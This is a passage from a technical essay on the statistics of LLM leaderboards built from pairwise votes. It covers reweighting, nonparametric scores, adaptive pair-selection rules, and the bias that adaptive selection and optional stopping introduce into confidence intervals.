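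$$V = \frac{4}{v}\cdot\frac{K}{4}\cdot\frac{4}{v} = \frac{K}{v^2}\times 4,$$

where 4 is the variance of one vote. In units of that variance, the difference between models $i$ and $j$ has variance

$$\frac{1}{v^2}\left(\sum_{k\neq i}\frac{1}{n_{ik}}+\sum_{k\neq j}\frac{1}{n_{jk}}+\frac{2}{n_{ij}}\right),$$

and the average over all pairs simplifies to

$$\frac{2}{v}\times\text{the mean of }\frac{1}{n_{ij}}.$$

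In the example with 50 models, ten of which have a sampling weight of 3 and forty a weight of 1, a pair gets $N/2{,}385$ votes times the product of its two weights. That product is 9 for 45 pairs, 3 for 400 and 1 for 780. The mean of $1/n_{ij}$ is therefore

$$\frac{2{,}385}{N}\times\frac{45/9+400/3+780}{1{,}225} \approx \frac{1{,}788}{N},$$

and multiplying by 2/50 gives an average variance of $71.5/N$. The same votes without reweighting give $59.1/N$, and a balanced design gives $49/N$. Reweighting thus costs about 21% more votes, and balance would have reached the same target with about a third fewer votes than the reweighted sample needs.

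Reweighting raises the variance by 20% to 21% for all three kinds of pair. The variance becomes $27.6/N$ between two top models, $54.7/N$ between a top model and one of the other forty, and $82.7/N$ between two of the other forty. It rises even between top models because a vote between two of them now counts a ninth as much as a vote between two of the other forty.

The formula also gives a second reason to prefer balance. For a fixed total number of votes, the mean of $1/n_{ij}$ is smallest when all the $n_{ij}$ are equal. So if the models are equally strong and the organiser intends to weight every pair equally, splitting the votes evenly among the pairs is best, and proving this doesn't require eigenvalues.

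Reweighting increases the standard error most for pairs with few votes. Suppose that 20 equally strong models have 100 votes on every pair except one, which has a single vote. Without reweighting, the estimated difference between those two models has a standard error of 12 Elo points, because votes on other pairs supply almost all the evidence. With full reweighting, the single vote counts as much as the 100 votes on any other pair, and the standard error rises to 36 points.

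Reweighting is more likely to help when there are more votes. In the 50-model example with 100,000 votes, it raises the typical standard error from 8.4 to 9.3 points, so it lowers the total error only if unequal sampling would otherwise shift a typical difference by more than about 4 points. With a million votes, that threshold falls to 1.2 points. A large arena therefore has good reason to reweight pairs that have plenty of votes, but a small labelling project may do better without reweighting.

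When Arena introduced the new scheme, it noted that reweighting widens the intervals and produces more ties, especially on leaderboards with few votes per model. Arena now shows ties as a rank spread. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank adds the number of other models whose intervals overlap its own. In the Arena-Rank example, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro has an interval from 1,082 to 1,114 points, which gives it a rank spread of 2 to 6 among the ten models shown. If the variance were 21% higher, every interval would be a tenth wider and the spread would be 2 to 7.

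### Scores that do not assume Bradley–Terry

Another approach is to decide what the score should mean before choosing a model. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, define scores directly from the win probabilities of all pairs on each prompt, averaged over prompts. How often the site draws a pair does not enter the definition. They study three main targets:

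- The average win rate, also called the Borda score, is a model's mean probability of beating each of the others.
- The Bradley–Terry projection is, up to a constant factor, a model's average log-odds against the others. It equals the Bradley–Terry score where that model holds.
- Rank centrality imagines a rater who keeps switching between models and tends to move to the ones that win. A model's score is the share of time the rater spends on it in the long run.

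These targets can rank models differently. Suppose B beats A in 55% of votes on every prompt, A beats C in 99% and B beats C in 90%. B has the higher average win rate, 72.5% against 72%, but the Bradley–Terry projection puts A 116 points ahead of B because the step from 90% to 99% is large in log-odds. Averaging prompt by prompt also changes the scores. In the example with two kinds of prompt, the projection averages A's leads over C of 0 and 800 points to get 400, whereas a balanced fit to the pooled votes gives 230.

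To estimate a target, Frauen and colleagues first train a machine-learning model to predict the outcome for any prompt and pair. The predictor can use an AI judge's verdict as one of its inputs. They then compute the scores from the predictions and correct them with the real votes:

$$\hat\theta = \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[F(\hat\mu(x_t)) + \sum_{i\neq j}\frac{S_{t,ij}}{\hat\pi_{ij}(x_t)}\,J_{ij}\,\bigl(y_{t,ij}-\hat\mu_{ij}(x_t)\bigr)\right].$$

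Here $x_t$ is a prompt, $\hat\mu$ are the predicted win probabilities and $F$ turns them into scores. $S_{t,ij}$ is 1 if a rater compared models $i$ and $j$ on that prompt and 0 otherwise, and $\hat\pi_{ij}$ is the probability of that comparison. $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly the score depends on the pair, and $y_{t,ij}$ is the vote. The inverse weights apply only to the prediction errors, so accurate predictions reduce the noise. Each prediction comes from a predictor trained on other votes, so that overfitting does not hide the errors.

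In simulations with three models and 1,000 to 3,000 prompts, Frauen and colleagues checked how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores. Coverage was 94–97% for the average win rate, 91–95% for rank centrality and 85–90% for the Bradley–Terry projection. Each figure comes from 100 runs and has a margin of error of 5 to 8 percentage points, but the projection's intervals were probably somewhat too narrow. Without the correction, coverage was only 5–20%, because the intervals didn't account for the predictor's errors.

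Another simulation, with four models, added a cycle of increasing strength. An estimator that assumed Bradley–Terry had the smallest error when there was no cycle, but the projection did better once the votes departed from Bradley–Terry. The projection is more general but has more variance, which is the same kind of tradeoff as in reweighting.

On 32,980 early Arena votes comparing 20 models, the rankings from all three targets largely agreed with an earlier published ranking, though the Bradley–Terry projection differed from it most.

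Rare pairs are a problem for this method for the same reason as for inverse weighting. In the coverage simulations, every pair had at least a 5% chance of a vote on each prompt. A site that draws one pair per prompt from 50 models gives the average pair a chance of 0.08%, about 60 times lower, so a single surprising vote gets a weight of about 1,225 in the correction. Frauen and colleagues warn that their estimates can become unstable in such cases and suggest capping the weights. A cap reduces the noise, but it gives rare pairs less than their full share of the correction, so the scores again depend partly on the sampling.

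The method also assumes that, for a given prompt, whether a vote is missing does not depend on what the vote would have been. This assumption could fail if visitors leave without voting because both answers are poor, and the correction cannot remove the resulting bias. For a pair the site never draws, the score depends entirely on the predictor, because there are no votes to correct it.

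## Choosing the next pair from earlier votes

An organiser who sees each vote as it arrives can use adaptive selection, which chooses the next pair based on earlier votes. Those votes show which models are close in strength and which scores are still uncertain, and the best allocation of further votes depends on both. Most adaptive rules estimate how much one more vote on each pair would help, then favour the pairs where it would help most. Adaptive selection usually reduces the number of votes needed only slightly if the organiser wants to estimate every difference between the models, but it can reduce the number greatly if the organiser only wants to find the best few models or place one new model.

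### Arena's 2024 rule

Chiang and colleagues proposed drawing each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would shrink the uncertainty about its win rate. If pair $a$ has $n_a$ votes so far and an estimated variance of $\hat\Sigma_{aa}$, the probability of drawing it next is

$$P_t(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_{aa}}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_{aa}}{n_a+1}}.$$

The first term is the pair's current standard error and the second is its standard error after one more vote. The formula requires at least one vote on every pair, since it divides by $n_a$.

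A pair is more likely to be chosen next if it has few votes or if its outcome is hard to predict. If two pairs are equally hard to predict, one with two votes is 6.4 times as likely to be chosen as one with eight. If two pairs have the same number of votes, one split 50–50 is 1.7 times as likely to be chosen as one split 90–10.

The rule targets the win matrix (the table of win rates for all pairs), not the Bradley–Terry scores. To test it, Chiang and colleagues fitted scores to 213,576 Arena votes, treated those scores as the truth, and used them to simulate new votes. They counted how many votes each method needed to reach a given precision.

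| Quantity estimated | Precision | Votes with random pairs | Votes with the active rule | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win matrix | 0.2 | 6,800 | 4,400 | 35% |
| Bradley–Terry scores | 0.3 | 17,200 | 16,400 | 5% |

The baseline in this test is random sampling, which balances votes across pairs only on average. With 50 models, about the number on the site at the time, 6,800 votes come to 5.6 per pair, and random sampling would leave about 9% of pairs with two votes or fewer. The active rule quickly adds votes to such pairs, but so would a fixed round robin that ignores the outcomes. Part of the 35% therefore probably comes from better balance.

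The scores benefit much less because they combine votes from the whole network of comparisons. If a pair has only two direct votes, its win rate is very uncertain, but votes on other pairs still determine the difference between the two models' scores fairly precisely.

### Where the rule settles

The long-run allocation follows from the formula by a short derivation. Suppose that $\hat\Sigma_{aa}$ is the variance of a single vote, $p(1-p)$, and that every pair already has many votes. The difference between the two square roots is then approximately

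$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{2\,n_a^{3/2}}.$$

If the pair's share of the votes settles at $\pi_a$, it has $n_a = \pi_a t$ votes after $t$ votes in total. For the share to stay there, the site must also draw the pair with probability $\pi_a$. The factor $t^{-3/2}$ is the same for every pair and cancels, which leaves

$$\pi_a \propto \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\pi_a^{-3/2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_a \propto \bigl(p(1-p)\bigr)^{1/5}.$$

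The fifth root removes most of the differences between pairs. When the stronger model wins 90% of the time, the pair has 36% of an even pair's variance but gets 82% as many votes. When the stronger model wins 99% of the time, the pair still gets about half as many votes as an even pair.

Chiang and colleagues define the variance slightly differently, dividing each outcome by the probability of drawing its pair. If the second-listed model wins with probability $\theta$ and the site draws the pair with a small probability $P$, this variance is about $\theta/P$. The same derivation then gives shares proportional to $\theta^{1/6}$. A 90–10 pair gets 110% of an even pair's votes if the stronger model is listed second, and 76% if it is listed first. Listing order should not matter, so this is a flaw in the formula, but the shares are still close to equal.

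With either variance, the rule ends up near a balanced design. It mainly evens out the vote counts faster than choosing pairs at random would.

### Estimating every score or win rate

Another method aims for balance on purpose. Yuan, Feng and colleagues developed it in *UNICBE* (2025), and it chooses two models and a prompt together. For models $i$ and $j$ on prompt $k$, it calculates

$$2^{-n_{ij}} \times 2^{-m_{ik}-m_{jk}} \times \epsilon_{ij} \times 2^{-n_i-n_j}$$

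and picks the combination with the highest value. Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of earlier comparisons of the pair, $m_{ik}$ is how often model $i$ has already appeared on prompt $k$, $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the standard error of the pair's win rate, and $n_i$ is the total number of comparisons for model $i$.

The counts affect the choice of pair more than the uncertainty does. One more comparison of a pair halves the first factor. A pair with a 90–10 split has 60% of the standard error of an evenly split pair with the same number of votes, if the standard error is calculated from the variance of a single vote. The method therefore builds a nearly balanced design one comparison at a time, and the outcomes mostly affect the choice between pairs with similar counts.

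Balance is worth aiming for because models can do unusually well or badly against particular opponents. In more than 1.7 million Arena votes, Yuan and colleagues found 81 cycles in which model A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. They included pairs with as few as 50 comparisons, so some of these cycles must be due to chance. If each opponent adds its own error and the errors cancel over the full set, sampling opponents evenly keeps the remaining error small. Counting one error twice adds four times as much variance as counting it once, while counting two different errors once each adds only twice as much.

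Yuan and colleagues tested the method on the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval benchmark, mostly with GPT-4o as the judge. They repeatedly drew 15 models from a set of 20 and averaged the results over 10,000 runs. The new method needed over 17% fewer comparisons than random sampling to reach the same accuracy, and it also beat Arena's rule. Comparing every model with one fixed reference was by far the worst approach. They measured accuracy by agreement with the results of comparing every pair on every prompt, which favours a method that samples evenly.

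Two other results suggest that the gain comes from balance. Performance fell significantly when Yuan and colleagues drew combinations at random in proportion to the formula's value instead of always taking the highest. Removing the factors that even out pairs and prompts also hurt performance more than removing the uncertainty factor. Arena's rule lost its advantage over random sampling when the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo was the judge. The balanced method again did best with human votes on another benchmark, MT-Bench, but that test had only six models and its results fluctuated more.

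An organiser can pick the pair that most improves the estimated information matrix instead of aiming directly for balance. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose pairs this way in *Fewer Battles, More Gain*, using either the A-criterion or the D-criterion. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses the D-criterion to choose pairs of answers for training a reward model.

The gain from one vote is easy to calculate for the D-criterion. If $V_{ij}$ is the current variance of the difference between models $i$ and $j$, a vote on that pair multiplies the determinant of the information matrix by

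$$1 + p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\,V_{ij}.$$

The best next pair is therefore one where a vote would be informative and the difference in strength is still uncertain. When all the models are equally strong, only the uncertainty matters, so the rule favours models and pairs that have had fewer votes and moves towards the balanced design.

When strengths differ, the two criteria can lead to different pairs. The earlier example of models A, B and C, with scores of 0, 1 and 3, shows this after 100 votes on each pair. Under the D-criterion, the next vote goes to A–B, where the product of information and variance is largest. Under the A-criterion, it goes to B–C, because that vote would reduce the average variance most.

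Liu and colleagues report that their method was more efficient than existing ones on simulated and real data. The possible gain from any such rule depends on how far apart the models are. In the earlier example of 20 models spread over 222 Elo points, the average vote under an even split already provides 93% of the maximum information, so no other allocation can reduce the average variance by more than about 7%.

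Frauen and colleagues derive an A-optimal policy for their method, which does not assume Bradley–Terry. For a prompt $x$, the policy asks for a vote on models $j$ and $k$ with probability

$$\pi_{jk}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the vote} \times (\text{influence on the scores})^2}{\lambda\,c_{jk}}},$$

written here for votes without ties. The cost of the vote is $c_{jk}$, and $\lambda$ keeps the total within the budget. The policy also raises very low probabilities to a fixed minimum, so that no pair disappears. The organiser needs estimates of the win probabilities, which can come from earlier votes or an AI judge.

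Which pairs the policy favours depends on how the score is defined. If the score is a model's average win rate, every pair has the same influence, and the probability of choosing a pair is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which favours evenly matched pairs. If the score is the average log-odds (the Bradley–Terry projection), a pair's influence is proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$, because a small change in a win rate near 0 or 1 changes the log-odds a lot. The probability is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which favours lopsided pairs.

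The next table compares a 90–10 pair with an even pair, assuming that votes cost the same, win rates are the same on every prompt, and the minimum and maximum probabilities have no effect.

| Allocation | Votes on a 90–10 pair for every 100 on an even pair |
|---|---|
| Balanced design | 100 |
| Arena's 2024 rule, with the variance of a single vote | 82 |
| A-optimal policy for average win rates | 60 |
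| A-optimal policy for average log-odds | 167 |

The last figure applies without the Bradley–Terry assumption, when the organiser has to estimate a lopsided pair's log-odds from that pair's own votes, which takes many votes. The best designs under the Bradley–Terry model give lopsided pairs fewer votes or drop them, because they can use evidence from a chain of closer pairs instead.

Frauen and colleagues compared the policy with random labelling on synthetic data, using 1,500 prompts and a budget of 2,000 votes. These are the mean squared errors over 50 runs, multiplied by 100, with 95% confidence intervals:

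| Score | A-optimal policy | Random policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 0.130 ± 0.031 | 0.141 ± 0.030 |
| Bradley–Terry projection | 2.861 ± 0.670 | 2.974 ± 0.585 |
| Rank centrality | 0.017 ± 0.004 | 0.020 ± 0.005 |

With the policy, the error is 8% lower for the average win rate, 4% lower for the projection and about 15% lower for rank centrality. All three pairs of intervals overlap widely, so the experiment doesn't show a large gain and is weak evidence that the policy helps.

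### Comparing only models with similar scores

A simpler rule is to compare only models whose current scores are close. *Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard that collects votes inside two apps, one for chatting with fictional characters and one for practical tasks. By July 2025 it had 501,003 usable comparisons of 49 models. The leaderboard first paired models at random, then switched to this rule, called proximity sampling.

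Proximity sampling sets a threshold $h$ and pairs a model only with others whose scores are within $h$ points of its own. If too few models are that close, it uses the nearest ones. Among the allowed pairs, it favours those with the fewest comparisons so far. The result is roughly a balanced design restricted to close pairs.

Wang and colleagues simulated 100 models with ratings spread over 1,000 Elo points. Compared with random pairs, proximity sampling reduced the total variance of the scores by 37% with 10,000 votes and by 32% with a million. In a related simulation, a threshold of around 150 points gave the smallest errors and the best agreement with the true ranking.

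The wide range of ratings explains most of this gain. If the scores are spread evenly over 1,000 points, the average vote under an even split carries only 53% of the information of a vote between equally rated models. Many votes go to pairs whose outcome is almost certain, and moving them to closer pairs nearly doubles the information they provide. On a list that spans only 222 points, the gain from proximity sampling is also limited to about 7%. Proximity sampling is therefore most useful for a list that mixes very weak and very strong models.

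A narrow threshold makes each vote more informative but makes the estimated differences between distant models less precise. Suppose 20 models are spaced evenly over 222 Elo points and raters cast 19,000 votes. If raters compare each model only with the three nearest on either side, 54 pairs get about 352 votes each. The standard error of the difference between the top and bottom models is then 24 points, compared with about 12 under the even split.

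The close pairs gain almost no precision in return. By Foster's theorem, the variances of the compared pairs, each weighted by the information in its votes, always add up to $v-1$. Concentrating votes on close pairs can therefore improve their average precision only by avoiding uninformative votes. In this example, the typical standard error for a close pair falls from 11–12 points to 11.

Wang and colleagues found the same tradeoff when they replayed 1,093,875 Arena votes on 129 models. They used the first 20% of the votes to get preliminary scores, then chose comparisons from the rest. With a narrow threshold, proximity sampling did worse than Arena's own mix of pairs. It caught up at a threshold of about 250 points, where it used 56% of the comparisons. With 66% of the comparisons, its typical error was 3.07 points, while Arena's mix needed 75% to reach 3.00, so proximity sampling used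 about an eighth fewer comparisons for nearly the same error. The reference scores came from the full set of votes, so both errors would shrink to zero if all the votes were used.

On the live platform, Wang and colleagues compared the actual votes with a simulated set of the same size in which all pairs were equally likely. Fifteen models had fewer votes under proximity sampling than in the simulated set, but 11 of them had more stable scores. Some recently added models had less stable scores because they had few votes.

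Proximity sampling does not always guarantee a connected network, although Wang and colleagues write that it does. Suppose the five strongest models are within $h$ points of each other, the next model is more than $h$ points away from all of them, and the minimum neighbourhood size is five or fewer. The rule then never pairs one of the top five with any other model. Earlier votes on random pairs may still connect the two groups, but proximity sampling does not strengthen that connection.

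Comparing only close models also makes the scores depend more on the Bradley–Terry model being right. Reweighting cannot correct the resulting errors because distant pairs have no votes to reweight. An organiser who uses proximity sampling can guard against both problems by reserving some votes for pairs chosen at random from the whole list.

### Finding the best few models

Adaptive selection saves far more votes when the organiser wants to identify the best models and doesn't need precise scores for the others. The organiser can then drop clearly weaker models early.

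For example, suppose that 50 models compete, 45 of them are at least 100 points behind the leader, and the organiser wants to tell the remaining five apart when they differ by 20 points. Suppose also that every vote is treated as if it came from an evenly matched pair, and that resolving a gap requires a 95% confidence interval with a half-width equal to the gap. An even split over all 50 models needs about 57,000 votes to resolve a 20-point gap. The organiser can instead use about 2,300 votes to resolve a 100-point gap, drop the 45 weaker models, and use about 4,600 more votes on the five finalists. The total of about 6,900 is an eighth of what the even split needs, but it excludes the extra votes needed to allow for checking the results more than once. The scores of the 45 eliminated models are also less precise, with standard errors of about 50 points.

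In *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) apply elimination when there are several objectives, such as code, mathematics and following instructions. They look for the Pareto frontier, which is the set of models that no other model beats on every objective. A model that is best at code stays on the frontier even if it is poor at mathematics.

Their method works in phases. In each phase, every undecided model faces opponents drawn at random from the full list, separately for each objective, and its wins are used to estimate its average win rate. Once the evidence about a model is strong enough, the method classifies it as on or off the frontier and stops collecting votes for it. Eliminated models remain available as opponents, because removing them would change what the average win rate means. The sample for each undecided model grows roughly fourfold each phase, so the method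 can detect gaps about half as large. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the method finds the right frontier with at least a chosen probability, here 95%.

Shan and colleagues tested the method by drawing votes from three Arena datasets, which covered general chats (35 models, five objectives), web searches (eight models, nine objectives) and questions about images (12 models, eight objectives). They compared it with three uniform methods. The first was identical except that it never stopped sampling a model early. The second sampled all pairs and objectives equally and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, and the third sampled in the same way but used raw win rates. The table shows the number of votes each uniform method needed as a multiple of the number their method needed.

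| Uniform baseline | Votes needed relative to the adaptive method |
|---|---|
| Same method without elimination | 4.0 to 16.5 times |
| Equal sampling with a Bradley–Terry fit | 1.2 to 18.3 times |
| Equal sampling with raw win rates | 15 to 301 times |

The first row is the fairest measure of the benefit of adaptive selection, because its two methods differ only in elimination. The other rows also reflect differences in how efficiently the methods use votes and in their stopping rules. On one dataset, equal sampling with a Bradley–Terry fit needed only 20% more votes, so a good statistical model can provide much of the benefit of elimination.

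All four methods found the right frontier in all 100 runs on every dataset, although the target allowed errors in 5% of runs. The stopping rules are therefore cautious, and each method could probably have stopped earlier.

Elimination saves few votes when all the models are equally hard to classify. Shan and colleagues simulated a case in which one model was best on every objective and all the others were equally far behind. The adaptive method had no group of models to drop early, so it needed nearly the same number of votes with or without elimination. In eight other simulations with more varied models, it needed between 1.25 and 111 times as many votes without elimination as with it.

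With only one objective, the corresponding problem is to find the top $k$ models. Shan and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Motti Goldberger and Nils Rudi that solves it with the fewest possible comparisons as the required confidence approaches 100%.

### Measuring one new model

A new model has no votes, while the others may have thousands, so an organiser who wants its score quickly should include it in most comparisons. With 50 models, including it in every comparison collects its votes 25 times as fast as drawing pairs at random.

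UniCBE does this automatically because it favours models with few comparisons. In one test, Yuan and colleagues started with 11 models and added another after every 2,000 comparisons. UniCBE needed less than half as many comparisons as random sampling. Each of the original models had appeared in about 364 comparisons when the first new model arrived. If the new model takes part in every comparison, it catches up after about 400. Random sampling would include it in only about 67 of those 400. Comparing every model with a fixed reference also did well in this test, since new comparisons then go to the new model.

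The choice of opponent also matters, but less. The organiser needs 37% more votes to reach the same precision when the opponent's rating is 200 points away than when the ratings are equal.

Inclusion Arena uses a binary search to find suitable opponents for a new model. The new model first plays a fixed number of battles against the model in the middle of the ranking. If it wins most of them, the search moves to the upper half, and if it loses most, to the lower half. The search stops when the new model wins about half its battles or fewer than three candidates remain. In the replay of Arena votes, Wang and colleagues used ten battles per round, so a list of 100 models would take about six rounds, or 60 votes.

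Ten votes are few for such a decision. A new model that is 100 points stronger than its opponent has an 11% chance of losing most of the ten votes, which sends it into the wrong half. It also has a 16% chance of winning exactly five, which ends the search with a score 100 points too low. The initial score has a standard error of about 110 points because it is based only on the votes against the last opponent. It is accurate enough to choose the next opponents, and later fits that use all the votes can correct it.

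Oyarhoseini and colleagues choose votes to narrow the confidence interval of one target model, which may be new or established. They approximate the variance of its score by 1 divided by the total information in its own votes, then add the votes that they predict will reduce this variance most. In practice, they mainly compare the target with models of similar strength.

They tested the method on six datasets, with three targets in each and 12 added votes per target. Their method narrowed the interval by 0.37% on average, compared with 0.32% for a version of Arena's rule that favoured pairs with the target, and 0.02% for random pairs. The advantage over Arena's rule is small compared with the variation between datasets, and Arena's rule did better on one dataset. The stronger model won every added vote, so the test did not include the randomness of real votes.

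All three percentages are small because the targets already had many votes. In the largest language-model dataset, a typical model had about 1,800 votes, and 12 more against equally strong opponents would narrow its interval by about 0.3%. Random pairs did so badly mainly because they rarely included the target. With the 64 models in that dataset, fewer than one in 30 would include it. Pairing the target with random opponents would have been a fairer baseline and would probably have come much closer to the other two rules.

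## Whether error bars survive adaptive selection

The variance formulas so far assume that the organiser fixes the number of votes on each pair before anyone votes. Organisers break this assumption when they use the votes to choose which pair comes next, when to stop, or which results to publish. The averages can then be wrong even if every vote is honest and the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right.

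A tiny example with two equally strong models, A and B, shows all three effects. A's true win rate is 50%.

| What depends on the votes | Rule | Average reported win rate of A |
|---|---|---|
| The next pair | A second vote goes to A–B if A wins the first, and to another pair if A loses | 37.5% |
| The stopping time | Voting ends at A's first win | 69% |
| The published result | Two identical copies of A get one vote each, and the developer publishes the better result | 75% |

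Under the first rule, a loss leaves A's win rate at 0% permanently, while a win leads to a second vote that may lower it. The win rate is therefore too low on average, because only a lucky win can be corrected by another vote. Stopping at a win and publishing the better result both bias the result upward.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, proved that these directions are general. Rules that sample an option more after good results bias its average downwards, while rules that stop sooner or select an option because of good results bias it upwards. For the first two cases they also give the size of the bias. If $\hat\mu$ is the average and $n$ the number of votes behind it,

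$$\text{bias} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(\hat\mu, n)}{E(n)}.$$

The covariance of two quantities never exceeds the product of their standard deviations. The bias is therefore at most the standard deviation of the average times the relative variation in the number of votes. If the number of votes on a pair varies by 10%, the bias is at most a tenth of a standard error, which hardly matters for a 95% interval. The bias is much larger when a few early votes decide whether a pair gets any more votes.

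### When earlier votes choose the next pair

The usual normal confidence intervals still work in large samples if each pair's chance of selection stays above a positive floor and converges to a limit. Chiang and colleagues set these two conditions for Arena's win rates. Whatever rule picked the pair, the outcome of a vote minus its true win probability averages zero, given everything that came before. The sum of many such differences is approximately normal if the total information behind them is predictable. The floor keeps information on every pair growing, and the limit keeps chance results early on from permanently affecting how much information is collected on each pair.

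*On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019) gives sufficient conditions for averages to converge to their true values. Convergence alone does not make the error bars correct, as a small tournament shows.

Suppose raters compare four equally strong models in two rounds, with 100 votes per pair. The first round compares A with B and C with D. In the second, a fixed plan compares A with C and B with D, while an adaptive plan compares the two winners with each other and the two losers with each other. The compared pairs form a ring either way, so the information matrix is the same. The formula therefore gives a typical error of 32 Elo points for the difference between two models under both plans. That is correct for the fixed plan, but the actual figure for the adaptive plan is 35 points.

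The adaptive errors are larger because the only first-round loser a first-round winner ever meets is the one it beat, so the second round cannot correct the luck that separated the two groups. More votes per match would shrink both errors but leave the adaptive one 9% above the formula, because the second-round pairings would still depend on chance. If the models differ in strength, however, enough votes make the winners predictable and the problem fades.

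Education researchers have met a stronger form of this problem. In comparative judgement, examiners read two pupils' essays at a time and pick the better one, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the choices into marks. Adaptive comparative judgement pairs essays that seem similar in quality. Its supporters reported very high reliability, measured by a coefficient that estimates how much of the variation in scores is real:

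$$\text{reliability} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared standard error}}{\text{variance of the estimated scores}}.$$

Adaptive pairing inflates the variance in the denominator, but the standard errors in the numerator do not rise to match. In the four-model tournament, the coefficient would be about 0.16 even though the models do not differ. The error can be much larger with more adaptive rounds. Bramley and Wheadon (2015) obtained values above 0.8 from simulated random data in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*.

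Critics objected that such simulations were unrealistic, so Bramley and Vitello ran a study with 150 English essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at 16. Eighteen examiners judged adaptively chosen pairs, and sixteen others judged random pairs. Most of the first group also compared nearly every pair within a subset of 20 essays, which let the researchers measure how much adaptive pairing inflated the reliability. Adaptive pairing gave a reliability of 0.97, which fell to 0.84 after correction. Random pairing gave 0.72 with slightly fewer judgements per essay. Adaptive pairing still looks more efficient after the correction, though the scores from random pairs agreed slightly better with outside measures of the pupils' work.

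Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, reanalysed these essays and explained why an ordinary fit gives no warning. The probability of the whole record of votes splits into two factors:

$$\prod_{i,j} p_{ij}^{\,c_{ij}} \;\times\; \prod_{r} P(\text{pairs in round } r \mid \text{earlier votes}),$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$. The second factor does not contain the scores, so the maximum-likelihood estimates from a given set of votes are the same whether the pairs were adaptive or random. But adaptive pairing makes some sets of votes more likely, including those that push the scores too far apart.

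A common remedy is a penalty that shrinks extreme scores towards the middle, which often amounts to adding small fractions of imaginary votes. The table shows the standard deviation of the essays' scores, in log-odds, under several fits. The last column uses all the judgements, about 31 per essay, and is the best guide to the true spread.

| Fit | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
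| No penalty | 4.60 | no finite fit | 1.52 |
| Firth's standard bias correction | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Imaginary votes against one average essay | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| Imaginary votes on every pair | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |

Without a penalty, the adaptive scores are three times too spread out. The penalty that works best adds imaginary votes to every pair, probably because this includes pairs far apart in score, which an adaptive rule rarely compares. But the right number of imaginary votes depends on how adaptive the rule is. A stronger penalty that suited the adaptively compared essays pulled the scores of the randomly compared ones too close together.

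Hamilton and Tawn therefore propose a bootstrap that simulates new assessments from the fitted scores, choosing pairs by the same selection rule, and measures how far the new estimates drift outwards. In simulations, subtracting this drift removed most of the bias. The method requires the exact rule, so they could not apply it to the essays because the specification of the pairing algorithm was unavailable. An arena that publishes its votes should also publish its selection rule so that others can apply this correction.

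Arena's scores are less vulnerable to adaptive selection than the essay marks, because a model on Arena gets thousands of votes, while each essay had only about 14 adaptive judgements. Arena's 2025 weights also depended on results mainly at the edge of the top ten, where a model that slipped to eleventh through bad luck got a third as many votes and so took longer to recover.

### When the votes decide when to stop

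Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), the site tested a new public model until it had 3,000 votes, or stopped earlier if the confidence interval was "small enough to distinguish it from surrounding models". A 95% interval has a 5% chance of excluding the true score if it is checked once, at a planned point. Each additional check adds another chance of error, and stopping once the model appears distinguishable from its neighbors tends to end testing when random variation has exaggerated the difference.

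Suppose a new model is exactly as strong as a well-measured neighbour, and the organiser checks the interval after every 300 votes. The chance that the interval separates the two models at least once is 19% over ten checks and 37% over a hundred evenly spaced checks. If it separates them at the first check, the reported gap is at least 39 Elo points, because no smaller gap would be significant after 300 votes.

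When two models are equal, this error averages out over many runs because either may appear ahead, but the site always exaggerates the lead of whichever model it reports as better. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) covers a similar rule, which stops as soon as two averages differ by a set amount.

The damage on a live leaderboard is partly temporary. The policy's stopping rule determined when a model joined, but the model kept receiving votes afterwards. Its score on the day of the announcement was therefore the least reliable, and it probably also received the most attention.

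In its policy of April 30, 2026, Arena (2026) replaced the rule with a looser one. A model joins the leaderboard once its rating "stabilizes", after at least 1,000 votes and typically more. The minimum reduces the chance of falsely separating a model from an equal neighbour, which is 11% with checks at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 votes. But the policy does not define "stabilizes". If it means that the interval is narrow enough, the rule is almost harmless, because the width depends mainly on the number of votes and hardly on who won them. If it means that the rating has stopped changing or has separated from its neighbours, the stopping time depends on the results, so the usual intervals are too narrow.

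An organiser who wants to check the results at any time can use intervals that remain valid at every sample size. Many of these are based on an imaginary bet, in which a gambler starts with one dollar and stakes a fixed fraction of her money on A in every vote, at even odds. If A is no better than B, her expected wealth cannot grow, and by a 1939 theorem of Jean Ville the chance that she ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The organiser can therefore check after every vote and declare A better once the gambler has 20 dollars, with at most a 5% risk of a false declaration over the whole experiment. The guarantee also covers adaptive pairing, because the bet stays fair however the organiser picked the pair.

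If A wins 60% of votes and the gambler stakes a fifth of her money each time, she needs about 150 votes on average to detect the difference. A single test planned for 150 votes would detect it about 80% of the time. This comparison favors the gambler, because a fifth is the best stake for a 60% win rate, and nobody knows the win rate in advance.

The next table shows how much wider the interval becomes, using the half-width for a new model's score after 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents with known scores.

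| When the interval is valid | Half-width in standard errors | Half-width in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| One planned look | 1.96 | 12 |
| Ten planned, evenly spaced looks | 2.56 | 16 |
| Any time, tuned to be narrowest at 3,000 votes | 3.04 | 19 |

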